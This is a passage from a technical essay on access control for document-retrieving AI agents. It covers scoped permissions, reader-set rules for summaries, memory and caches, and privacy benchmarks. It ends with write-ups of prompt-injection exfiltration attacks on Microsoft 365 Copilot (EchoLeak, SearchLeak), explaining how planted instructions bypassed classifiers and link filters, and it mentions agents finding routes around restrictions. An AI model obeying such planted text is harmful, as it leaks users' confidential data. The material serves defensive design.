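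*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses a similar arrangement in its experiments. Researchers list the permitted actions and resources for every task in advance, and the model cannot add to the list. If the agent tries something else, the service returns a refusal, and the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

Written rules suit recurring jobs, such as the Monday summary of launch risks. Ana's questions are harder because something has to decide which rule applies to each one. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes using a classifier to decide, along with a ceiling for each role and a list of prohibited combinations. If the ceiling is enforced separately, a wrong classification can give the agent the wrong tools, but only ones the role allows.

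In Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, users write the permissions themselves. Each application describes its data as a hierarchy, for instance of folders and files. A permission pairs an action with a place in that hierarchy, and a question mark stands for any value:

read: Directory(launch)::File(?)

When the agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose Ana has granted access to the launch folder, and the agent requests the launch plan together with the original salary table. The salary table remains, so AC4A blocks the whole call. The same method works for agents that use a web browser, if the application identifies which data each part of a page contains.

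The check is only as reliable as the subtraction, which each application has to program itself. Sharma and Grossman consider the subtraction safe as long as its result contains nothing outside the original list. That condition is too weak, because a faulty function that always returned an empty result would satisfy it, and the check would then approve every call. The function must also keep everything on the list that the user's permissions do not cover.

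AC4A's evaluation consists of two case studies: a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. They show that developers can build such checks, but they don't show how often users would choose the right permissions. Before asking her question, Ana would have to know that the answer is in the launch folder and the incident tracker. If she didn't know, she might well grant access to everything.

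### Permissions computed from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, have the agent submit a plan of the calls it intends to make. A solver then finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that allows them all:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

so that, for every planned call, at least one chosen OAuth scope allows it

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses OAuth scope v and 0 if it does not, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. Suppose the agent plans to search for files and read one. One scope allows searching and two other operations, another allows reading and three others, and a third allows searching, reading and three others. Picking the narrowest scope for each call would allow seven operations in total, whereas the third scope alone allows five. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, an agent could get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than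 one way.

The user then refuses the result or approves it once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope checks each call before forwarding it. If the agent plans to delete messages because of an instruction in an email, the new plan needs an additional OAuth scope, and the user sees a request for it.

Zhu and colleagues also gave language models the plan and the list of OAuth scopes and asked them to choose the scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with MiniScope's solver in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models agreed in 20% to 34%. For requests that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's allowed 1.47 times as many. The comparison used MiniScope's own answers as the standard, so it could not show the models doing better. The result still suggests that a model is the wrong tool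 for this step. The solver and the checks added only 1% to 6% to the running time, while asking GPT-5 cost about six cents per request in the most complex setting.

The solver also found excessive permissions in products already in use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations although its tools needed only 32, and it could modify and delete email although it was advertised as read-only. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

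Counting operations is a crude measure of risk, since it rates three ways to delete a file as less risky than four ways to read one. Developers can use another measure, but the choice affects the result. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Google lists the OAuth scopes that would each be enough for an operation and lets the developer choose among them. It adds that MiniScope's paper does not discuss whether the solver's answer is the only best one.

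A bigger weakness for document retrieval is that MiniScope offers no protection within an OAuth scope. Once Ana has approved "files:read", the agent can open the salary table as easily as the launch plan. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the solver could be extended to check the values in each planned call, such as a file name, but warn that users might then approve the many detailed requests without reading them. They measured the size of the permissions, running time and user effort, but not how often attacks succeeded.

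### A model that matches tasks to tools

An authorisation server normally receives the OAuth scopes an agent requests but not what the user asked for. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trusted proxy that records the user's original words and passes them to the server. The server then judges whether each requested tool suits the task and issues a token for only those that do.

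They tested two ways of judging requests. In the first, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task, and the server compares the embedding of that description with those of the available tools. It approves a request if the requested tool is the closest match and similar enough. The second method asks a language model, GPT-4o, whether the requested tool suits the task.

El Helou and colleagues ran their tests on their own dataset, ASTRA, built from 12 MCP servers, and on an existing collection called Toucan. Most of the unsuitable tools came from the same server as the right one, which made them harder to reject. We can calculate both kinds of mistake from the precision and recall they report. The false grants below assume equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable requests, which fits the reported accuracy.

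| Method | Tools the task needs | False refusals, ASTRA | False grants, ASTRA | False refusals, Toucan | False grants, Toucan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 45% | 1% | 22% | 7% |
| Language model | 1 | 1% | 7% | 0% | 19% |
| Language model | 2 | 18% | 10% | 12% | 23% |
| Language model | 3 | 43% | 13% | 14% | 22% |

The language model did well on ASTRA's single-tool tasks but was much too strict when a task needed three tools. El Helou and colleagues attribute the better results on Toucan to the wording of its tasks, which often list actions that correspond closely to particular tools. ASTRA's tasks, like Ana's question, leave more to infer.

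These percentages are per tool, and one refusal can be enough to stop a task. If the model wrongly refuses each of three tools 43% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it blocks at least one of them in 1 − 0.57³ = 81% of tasks. El Helou and colleagues report a false refusal rate of 78% when they combine the decisions for each three-tool task, so a company that used this matcher unchanged would probably soon switch it off.

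GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. GPT-4o also wrote the ASTRA tasks, which could have made them easier for it to judge. But a better model would still only be deciding which tools to approve. Ana's question requires a tool that reads files, and approving that tool doesn't keep the agent away from the salary table.

### Progent: rules from a model, enforced by code

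In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules that name a tool and the values it may receive. For Ana's question, the first rules might allow only a search of the launch folder. When the search finds the launch plan, the model proposes a rule that allows opening that file. Ordinary code checks every call against the current rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

The model may read planted text while it updates the rules, so Progent does not rely on it to add permissions. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the calls allowed by the new rules P′ with those allowed by the old rules P:

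if allowed(P′) ⊆ allowed(P), apply the update automatically

otherwise, ask for approval

Shi and colleagues describe an expansion as an update that makes the set of permitted calls strictly larger. An update that replaced access to the launch plan with access to the salary table would make the set neither larger nor smaller, so the software must send it for approval too. Under this rule, an agent's permissions can only shrink unless an approver agrees. The approver may be a person, or a setting that accepts or rejects every request, but a setting that accepts everything removes the protection.

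On AgentDojo, a test of whether planted instructions can make an assistant do something harmful, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second test where the agent is also given a malicious tool, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. Much of the benefit comes from the first set of rules, which the model writes before the agent has read anything. In an earlier version of the paper, initial rules written by GPT-4o alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 3.8%.

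*The Same Zero* (2026), which examines what low attack rates can guarantee, notes that this result proves permissions cannot grow without approval, but not that the original rules were right. That depends on whoever or whatever wrote them. If the model's first rule for Ana's question allowed the agent to read every file, the solver would never flag a problem, because nothing would count as an expansion.

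The attack rates are also a poor measure of unnecessary reading. An attack counts as successful when the agent carries out a harmful task, so a test would not normally count a salary table that the agent opened and ignored. Progent does not control what the agent writes in its answer, so keeping the table's contents out of the answer depends on restricting what the agent reads.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

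A permission computed from an agent's plan can't be narrower than the plan requires. Suppose one tool opens a single file and another exports a whole folder. If Ana's agent plans to export the folder, MiniScope will correctly find the smallest permission for exporting folders, even if the task needs only one file.

Researchers call this over-privileged tool selection, and *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examines one possible remedy. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes another, which is to train a model to give its helper agents narrower permissions. In one example, a main agent had to decide whether satellite images justified a change to a boundary. It passed the images, the survey measurements and the legal definition to three helpers. Unlike the original model, the trained model gave each helper only the tools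 and folders its part required, and it still completed the task. This is only one example, so it does not show how often the training works.

A company can avoid part of the problem by not giving an agent powerful tools it doesn't need. An agent that answers questions rarely needs to export folders, and if it has no export tool, neither a poor plan nor a planted instruction can lead it to use one. The remaining tools all need the same access check, because an agent that cannot open a file may try to reach the same text through a search preview or a cached copy. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes around restrictions.

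### Documents the agent has not found yet

When Ana asks her agent what could delay the launch, neither of them knows that the answer is in the incident report. The agent learns this by reading the launch plan. A grant that covers only the documents known at the start would block access to the report, while one that covers anything the agent might discover would barely limit it. Zhou and Zhang regard the agent's incomplete plan at the start of a task as one of the basic difficulties in authorising agents.

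One response is to limit the agent's access in advance. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a model predicts what a task will need. Trusted software checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed limit before the agent sees any project files or tool results, so text planted in those files cannot raise the limit. This approach depends on a good prediction. For Ana's question, the model would have to predict that the agent needs the incident tracker.

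Staged grants start with less access and add more in steps. The Model Context Protocol does this with OAuth scopes. For documents, a written rule could let the agent search the launch folder first and then open incident reports that the launch plan links to. Code can enforce these stages without asking anyone for approval, but the person who writes the rule has to foresee which links the agent will need to follow.

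Approval on expansion, as in MiniScope and Progent, needs no such foresight. The agent asks when it discovers the incident report, and somebody decides.

All three methods can fail if the search tool returns text. In Ana's case, an ordinary search put a chunk of the salary table into the context before the agent had tried to open any document, so a rule about opening files would have come too late. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to make a call from permission to use a new resource that the call returns.

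A search tool could therefore return only references at first, such as an identifier and a folder for each result. The process would be:

1. The search removes everything Ana may not read, so she cannot learn about hidden documents from the references.
2. It returns references to the launch plan and the salary table, without any of their text.
3. Trusted software compares each reference with the task's rules. It approves the launch plan, and refuses the salary table or asks an approver about it.
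4. The agent receives the text of the launch plan only.

| Method | How the agent gets the incident report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling set in advance | The ceiling already includes the incident tracker | The prediction may be too narrow or too broad |
| Staged grant | Reading the launch plan opens the next stage | Somebody must foresee the route |
| Approval on expansion | An approver agrees to add the report | Interruptions and careless approvals |
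| References first | A rule or an approver releases its text | The agent cannot use the text to judge relevance |

References work well with any of the other three methods because they let the system decide before the text reaches the model. They make the agent somewhat worse at choosing, since the one useful paragraph can be in a document with a dull title. The search tool can help by including its relevance score, which it has already computed from the text.

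### The cost of asking for approval

Approval requests are useful only if people read them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked users before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable, but users also paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

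How often users must confirm an action depends heavily on the design. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of requests to an agent that used Gmail, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. For someone who makes 20 requests a day, that is about 4 to 12 interruptions. A simulated security-conscious user had to confirm four times as often when the system asked about individual operations instead of OAuth scopes. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, 6% of Progent's rule updates needed approval, but this figure can't be compared directly with MiniScope's share of requests.

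Fixed boundaries can replace many of these permission requests. Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox where it could write within the project but had no network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%. Anthropic also lets a model approve some actions automatically, but the model misses roughly 17% of the actions in which the agent goes further than it should.

The choice of approver matters as much as the number of requests. If the system asks Ana whether her agent may open the salary table, she can say yes, and the ACL will not stop her. Asking her guards against her agent's mistakes, but not against her own curiosity. For folders such as pay and disciplinary records, the company should have the folder's owner decide, or write a rule that excludes them from general questions. Ana can then approve the ordinary additions, such as a second incident report, and will see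 few enough requests to read them.

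## Who may read a summary

Even if all the earlier checks work and the context for Ana's question contains only the launch plan and the incident report, the agent's answer is a new text with no ACL of its own. Other derived text, such as a summary, a cached answer or a note in the agent's memory, has the same problem.

A safe rule is to show a derived text only to people who may read everything it came from:

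readers(s) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

Here s is the derived text, and d₁ to dₙ are the documents in the context when the model wrote it. The reader set of the text is the intersection of the reader sets of its sources:

| Sources | Who may read the summary |
|---|---|
| Launch plan | Ana, Ben, Carl |
| Launch plan and incident report | Ana, Ben |
| Launch plan, incident report and reorganisation memo | Ben |

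Ana and Ben may read a summary of the launch plan and the incident report, but Carl may not. An answer in the shared channel may therefore use only the launch plan, even though Ana, who asked the question, may read both.

A summary may need as much protection as its sources, even though it leaves out detail. Liu and colleagues tested summarising as a defence in their study of graph retrieval. It reduced leakage when an attacker tried to extract anything at all, but could increase it when the attacker asked about a particular subject, because the summaries kept or even emphasised the sensitive details.

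### Denning's lattice

The rule follows from a much older theory. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access control governed who could open a file but ignored where the contents went next. Denning's model gives every file, variable and user a security class, and A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B. The class of anything computed from A and B together is A ⊕ B, which must have two properties:

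1. A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B, so both inputs may flow into the result.
2. If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C, so any place that may receive both inputs may also receive the result.

These properties make A ⊕ B the least upper bound of A and B, which is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. A set of classes is a lattice if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and information that combines medical and financial records may flow only to places that may hold both kinds.

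To apply this to summaries, let a document's class be its reader set. Information may then flow from A to B if everyone in B is also in A. For a summary of two sources with reader sets A and B, the first property requires every reader to belong to both sets, because anyone else would see material from a source they may not read. The second requires the summary to be open to everyone who belongs to both, because they could have read both sources themselves. The summary's reader set must therefore be A ∩ B.

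Denning also explains why the rule must count documents that the answer never mentions. Suppose a program sets b to 0 if a is 0, and otherwise does nothing. If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who sees b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the program left b unchanged. An agent can leak in the same way. If it usually recommends the repair team as the contact for database questions but stops doing so after reading the reorganisation memo, a regular reader might notice the change, even though the answer contains nothing from the memo.

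### Answers that other people can read

A requester-scoped token names Ana, so the document store correctly gives her agent the incident report. If the agent replies in the channel, Carl can read what the report says. According to Okta, OAuth worked for two decades because applications returned data to the same person who had authorised the access. In a shared place, the agent has to meet a stricter condition:

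for every item d in C and every person v in the audience: may_read(v, d)

Okta illustrates the problem with a scenario from the OpenID Foundation. A chief financial officer sets up an agent in a Slack channel, where it works with the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the agent's reply reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel. A requester-scoped token would have prevented the agent from using the officer's permissions to answer the analyst. But if the officer had asked, the token would have allowed the agent to read the salary file, and the whole channel would still have seen the figure.

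Okta proposes checking who is in the channel before the agent retrieves anything. An authorisation service works out what everyone there is allowed to read, and the agent gets a credential that covers only that, so it never fetches a salary file that someone in the channel isn't allowed to read.

Okta sells products for each part of this design and gives no measurements of how well it works. It cites four serious vulnerabilities from 2025 as examples of the same pattern. In three, an outside attacker could obtain data, and in the fourth, an attacker could impersonate a user. These cases do not show how often agents reveal restricted information to colleagues in an ordinary channel.

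There are two other ways to handle the audience:

| Method | What Ana gets | What the channel gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer privately | An answer from the plan and the report | Nothing | Colleagues have to ask again |
| Intersect permissions before retrieval | An answer from the plan | The same answer | The person with the narrowest access limits everyone |
| Ask first | Whatever she chooses | Whatever she chooses | Ana may not have the authority to share the report |

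If the agent asks first, it must ask Ana privately, so that Carl does not learn that a restricted source exists. She can safely choose between a private answer and a limited public one. But Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to pass it on, so someone with authority over the report should decide whether Carl may see its contents.

For Ana's question, the agent should probably post an answer based on the launch plan in the channel and send her a fuller one privately. It must write the public answer from a context that never contained the report, because a shortened version of the private answer would still depend on the report.

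The audience can also grow after the agent posts, because many chat systems show newcomers the earlier messages. If any employee can join a channel, the software should treat all employees as the audience. Other agents in the channel are also part of the audience if they can store what they read or repeat it elsewhere. If the software cannot determine who is present, it should use only public material.

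### Tests of agents in groups

A company might prefer to let the model judge what each person may see. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 265 scenarios where a team shares a system of agents. It labels each fact with who may see it and whether the task requires it. For example, someone arranging a meeting may need to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the colleague has a medical appointment. Every task has a correct solution that reveals nothing improper, and none of the users tries to obtain secrets.

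In the version below, every user had their own agent, the agents had no lasting memory, and their prompt gave them strong instructions to protect privacy.

| Model | Restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent | Required facts found | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.9% | 53.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |
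| Kimi K3 | 15.2% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a leak if it happened in any of the runs, which makes the leak rates higher than those for a single run. Human reviewers agreed only 81% of the time with the labels for who may see a fact, so some of the leaks are debatable.

In a version with a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, personal facts unrelated to the task appeared in the information the agent gathered in only 0.2% of cases, but private details attached to a useful fact, such as the reason for an absence, appeared in 35.7%. This suggests that summaries may leak such details too, because a model writing for a mixed audience often has to keep the useful part of a sentence and leave out the private part.

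Short tests may also make models look more reliable than they are. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. Agents that speak aloud in a group face the same difficulty. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tests whether a voice assistant withholds facts from a particular listener and checks with the right person before acting.

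### Summaries written in advance

Some search systems write summaries before anyone asks a question. GraphRAG, for example, builds a knowledge graph from a document collection and divides it into communities, which are groups of closely connected nodes. A model summarizes each community, and the system uses the summaries to answer broad questions such as "What are the main risks this quarter?" Other systems arrange chunks in a tree and summarize each branch, or have a model describe every name in a knowledge graph.

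The incident report and the reorganisation memo both mention "orders-db", so they may end up in the same community. The community's summary might say that the team repairing the database has not found the fault and will soon be disbanded. If the summary has no reader set, Ana can learn about the reorganisation without the search opening the memo. Checking every document and link would not help, because the model already combined the documents when the company built the index.

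Under the intersection rule, only Ben may read this summary. That is safe, but it also keeps Ana from reading what the summary says about the incident report. Deleting the part about the memo is difficult because the model has merged facts from both documents into one sentence. The system needs to separate documents with different readers before it writes the summary.

### Cached answers

A cache saves time by storing an answer and reusing it when someone asks a similar question. Suppose Ben privately asks what could delay the launch, and the agent answers from all three documents. Later, Ana asks almost the same thing. Because the two questions have similar embeddings, the cache returns Ben's answer. The agent retrieves nothing for Ana, so a permission check in the search tool never runs.

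The cache should store a list of sources with each answer and check that Ana may read all of them before reusing the answer for her. If she may not, the agent should write a new answer from scratch. Reusing Ana's answer for Ben is allowed, but he would miss the part about the memo. A cache that also requires both people to have the same permissions avoids this, though it can reuse fewer answers.

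### Memory carried between conversations

An agent's memory is riskier than a cache because the agent may use an old note to answer a different question. Ben could mention the reorganisation in a private conversation, and the agent could recall it a week later when Ana asks about staffing in the channel.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, proposes labelling every memory with the people who were present when the agent learned it. The agent may use a memory m only if:

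audience ⊆ readers(m)

Only Ben may read the note from his private conversation, so the agent cannot use it in the channel. All three may read what Ana said in the channel, so the agent may later use it in a private conversation with Carl. Tracking readers this way is more useful than keeping a separate memory for every conversation.

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. Searching the memory without permission checks put at least one forbidden item into 82% of contexts. With the rule, none of 200,000 contexts contained one, which follows from the design because the software checks every item before the model sees it. The histories deliberately included similar facts about other people, so the 82% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

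The rule also retrieved more of the useful memories. Recall@5, counting only items that everyone present was allowed to see, was 0.972 with the rule, 0.740 with separate memories for each conversation and 0.674 without checks. The unchecked search did worse because forbidden facts about other people took up places in the results. With no such facts competing, it did as well as the rule, at 0.974, but its recall fell to 0.616 when there were eight.

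Even without checks, the model substituted a fact about the wrong person in just 7 of 9,984 answers, so looking only at the answers would have missed most of the problem. This figure covers one kind of mistake, not every possible leak, but it shows that a forbidden item in the context may rarely cause an obvious error.

The rule depends on recording who was present, because a system without that record cannot work out who may read a note. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that current memory systems lose much of the structure of group conversations when they store them. The paper measured how useful the memories were, not whether they leaked.

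Shared memory protected restricted facts poorly when models had to decide what to store. In Gupta and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding private and shared memory raised the share of needed facts that the agents found by 14 to 25 percentage points. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent also rose, from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. The agents sent fewer messages to one another and instead wrote restricted facts into a store that everyone's agents could read.

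*GateMem* (2026) tests agents whose memory many people share, in settings that include offices and hospitals. The test tells the agent who is asking and what the access policy is. GPT-5.4 had these results:

| Method | Useful answers, office | Access failures, office | Useful answers, medical | Access failures, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 89.6% | 33.9% | 91.4% | 10.4% |
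| Ordinary retrieval | 74.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| Retrieval that uses the access policy | 76.0% | 19.9% | 37.1% | 10.9% |

Using the policy during retrieval reduced failures, but in the medical tests it also removed or withheld much of what people were entitled to know. The failure rates overstate the leaks somewhat, because a response that disclosed nothing still counted as a failure if the agent chose the wrong type of reply. Other responses were the right type but disclosed information they should have withheld. When a relative asked which of two medical charts belonged to a patient, one system marked its reply as redacted but still said that the patient had a chart about a sexually transmitted infection.

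### Summaries that outlive access

A reader set can become wrong after the model writes a summary. If Ana loses access to the incident report on Monday, a summary of it that lists her as a reader will still open for her on Tuesday. Zhou and Zhang say that checking only the first request is not enough, partly because cached results can remain available after a user loses access to their source.

The system should therefore store the sources of a summary and calculate the reader set whenever someone asks for it:

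readers(s, now) = readers(d₁, now) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ, now)

This removes Ana's access to the summary as soon as the report's ACL no longer includes her. It also gives Carl access if he is later allowed to read the report, but an old summary may still contain text that the owner deleted before then. The system should therefore also store the version of each source and rewrite the summary when a source changes.

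In Liu's design, deleting a memory also disables everything the agent derived from it, but Liu did not test this. Deletion is unreliable without such a link. *GateMem* includes requests to forget a fact, followed by attempts to recover it. With GPT-5.4, the memory system A-MEM failed in 7% to 37% of these attempts, depending on the setting. Neither design can retract a summary that Ana has already read or copied into her own notes.

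Denning warns that if a change of class removes a file from a user's view, the user can learn something from its disappearance. Suppose the agent keeps a running summary of launch risks that the whole channel can open, then adds a point from the memo. Only Ben may read the new version, so the summary disappears for Ana and Carl, who can guess that something restricted has come up. The agent should leave the old summary in place and create a separate one for Ben.

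People can also lose the record of sources by copying text. If Ana pastes a summary into a new document, that document has whatever ACL she gives it. Labels on the original do not help if the software that writes the summary ignores them, as Copilot Chat did in early 2026. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes a notice in which Microsoft confirmed the fault. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the affected folders presumably held whole threads, including incoming messages. A user could have pasted a summary of such an email into a channel where nothing showed that its source was confidential.

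### Reader sets that shrink

The main objection to the intersection rule is that it may leave a text with almost no readers. Suppose a summary has 50 sources, and each employee has a 95% chance of being allowed to read any one of them. If these permissions were independent, only about 8% of employees (0.95⁵⁰) could read the summary. Real permissions overlap more than this, since people in one department can usually read the same documents. Even so, each new source can only reduce the number of people who may read the summary, so an agent that keeps adding to the same notes will eventually make them unreadable to almost everyone, a problem researchers call label creep.

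Liu reports that intersection kept derived items usable in all eight test cases, whereas refusing to create them left none. This is weak evidence for how intersection would work in a company, because Liu's agent has a single owner who may read everything, so the intersection always contains at least one person. In Ana's company, a summary that combines a document for engineers with one for lawyers might have no permitted readers.

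The system can avoid much of the problem by grouping documents that share the same set of permitted readers and summarising each group separately. In Ana's company, this produces one summary of the launch plan, one of the incident report and one of the memo. Ana may read the first two, and the agent can combine them when she asks. With k different reader sets, the system needs only k summaries, whereas preparing one for every possible combination could require up to 2ᵏ − 1. However, no summary written in advance can describe a connection between documents in different groups.

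Another reply is to keep only the labels of sources that affected the text. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose the following method:

1. The model writes an answer y to the question q from the full context C.
2. The software picks a less restrictive label and forms a smaller context C′ from the documents that this label allows.
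3. It measures how much less likely the model would be to write y from C′. It uses perplexity, which is higher for text that the model finds more surprising, and accepts C′ if perplexity(y | q, C′) − perplexity(y | q, C) ≤ λ.
4. The model writes a new answer from C′ alone, and the software returns that answer with the less restrictive label.

Suppose the agent has read the launch plan and the incident report, but its answer gives only an equipment delivery date, which is in the plan. The agent would be almost as likely to give that answer if it had read only the plan, so it rewrites the answer using the plan alone and may post it in the channel.

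The last step protects the report. The software may misidentify which documents mattered, or a planted instruction may mislead it, but the text it returns comes from a context without the report. A mistake can make the answer worse without giving the model the report's text. Asking the model which sources it used and then releasing the original answer would not provide this protection.

A small leak of the kind Denning described remains, because the software decides whether to release the shorter version by comparing it with an answer that used the restricted documents. If the agent answers some questions in the channel and moves others to private messages, Carl can guess which ones involve documents he may not read.

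Siddiqui and colleagues first tested the method on contexts of 14 documents with a separate label each, which gives 16,384 possible combinations. It identified the exact combination in 86% of cases, whereas asking the model itself succeeded in 2% to 13%. With news articles marked as more or less trustworthy, it found a less restrictive label in only 39% to 57% of cases where one was possible, even when the search had found all relevant articles. The models were versions of Llama 2, from 2023, so newer ones may do better. The method also requires extra runs of the model, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of documents. *GIF* (2026) proposes directly measuring each input's influence on the output.

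### Facts that are sensitive together

The intersection rule can also be too lenient, because it does not cover secrets that an agent infers from permitted documents. Suppose every employee may read the on-call rota, which lists nobody from the repair team after March, and the room bookings, which show that human resources is meeting each member of that team this week. If the agent concludes that the team is about to be laid off, the rule allows it to post this in a staff channel, since everyone there may read both sources.

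Denning gives the example of a database with a list of names and a list of salaries, where a system can control names, salaries and matched pairs separately. The lattice can keep the pairs from someone who may see only one of the lists, but not from someone who may see both, because under the second property of ⊕, whatever may reach a person separately may also reach them in combination. To keep the pairs from someone who may see both lists, the company has to withhold one of the lists or add a separate rule against combining them.

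A company cannot write such rules for every combination, because a collection of 1,000 documents has 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups. It can cover a few combinations it knows to be dangerous, such as names with pay or health records. It can also restrict the source that reveals the secret, for example by hiding who attends meetings with human resources. It has to accept the risk from all other combinations.

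### Deliberate release

A summary may also be much less sensitive than its sources. Carl needs to know that the launch may slip by two weeks, even if he isn't allowed to read the incident report that explains why. The intersection rule forbids telling him, so somebody with authority over the report has to make an exception, which security researchers call declassification.

Liu's design allows such exceptions only when an authenticated person approves one particular item for one particular set of readers. Two approvals for different groups do not combine into approval for a larger group. An approval does not cover anything the agent later writes from the item. Deleting the record of an approval withdraws the approval from the next request onwards.

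Before approving the message to Carl, the report's owner should see its exact wording and the list of people in the channel. If the agent rewords the message afterwards, the owner needs to approve it again, because the new version might include the cause of the fault.

For routine updates, the owner could instead approve a fixed set of replies, such as "on track", "at risk" and "delayed", and have the agent post one every Monday at the same time. With three possible replies, each post can reveal at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information about the restricted documents, whatever the model has read.

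## Injected instructions and control over where retrieved data goes

The owner of a report can read and approve a message before an agent sends it, but the agent also sends data in ways that nobody reviews, such as loading an image or calling an outside tool. An attacker who plants instructions in a document can use these routes to extract data with the requester's own permissions.

### Attacks that use the requester's permissions

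Suppose Carl again plants a line in the launch plan that makes Ben's agent fetch the reorganisation memo. The document store correctly returns the memo, because the request came from Ben's agent and the token can't show that Carl's line caused it. The typed injections in Arceo and Narsing's test failed because the users who typed them had no access to the data, but Ben has access to the memo.

Scoping limits how much an attacker can get this way. With r for the requester, a for the agent and t for the task, the documents at risk are:

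{ d ∈ D : may_read(r, d) and permitted(a, t, d) }

An agent with an unrestricted service account puts the whole collection D at risk. A requester-scoped token reduces the data at risk to what Ben may read, and a limit on the task reduces it further. Some risk remains as long as the agent can read anything confidential, and it is greatest when the requester, like Ben, can open the most sensitive files.

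Security companies have found three sets of flaws of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches with the permissions of the employee who asks.

### EchoLeak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that needed only an email from outside the company. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering an employee's question, the text in it could make Copilot put private data into a web address. The employee's browser then contacted that address automatically. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything.

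Several safeguards failed. A classifier meant to detect planted instructions missed them, and the filter that removed external links from answers missed some link formats. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, but these included Microsoft services that could be made to contact an outside server. Copilot normally names its sources, but the email could stop Copilot from naming it.

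The attacker could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched for the question. A tighter limit on what Copilot fetches for each task would therefore have reduced the loss.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted input makes a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares it to a low-privilege program getting a more privileged one to fetch data for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy again.

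Microsoft fixed the flaw. It said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia's team, which sells a guardrail against such attacks, believed that no administrator setting could have prevented it.

### SearchLeak

In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the injected instruction came from a link rather than a document. The link opened Copilot's enterprise search on Microsoft's own website with text already filled in. Copilot treated that text as a request from the employee who clicked the link.

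Two later boundaries also failed. Microsoft's software neutralized dangerous formatting only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived. The browser's list of approved image sources included Bing, which would fetch images from outside servers.

The attacker's text directed the search, so the attack could reach data that Copilot had not already retrieved. Varonis says it could reach anything the employee could access, including email, meeting notes and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The published demonstration extracted only the title of an email, though a title can contain a security code.

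Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis described it on 15 June 2026. Varonis reports that Microsoft classed its severity as critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, partly because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

### ReLeak

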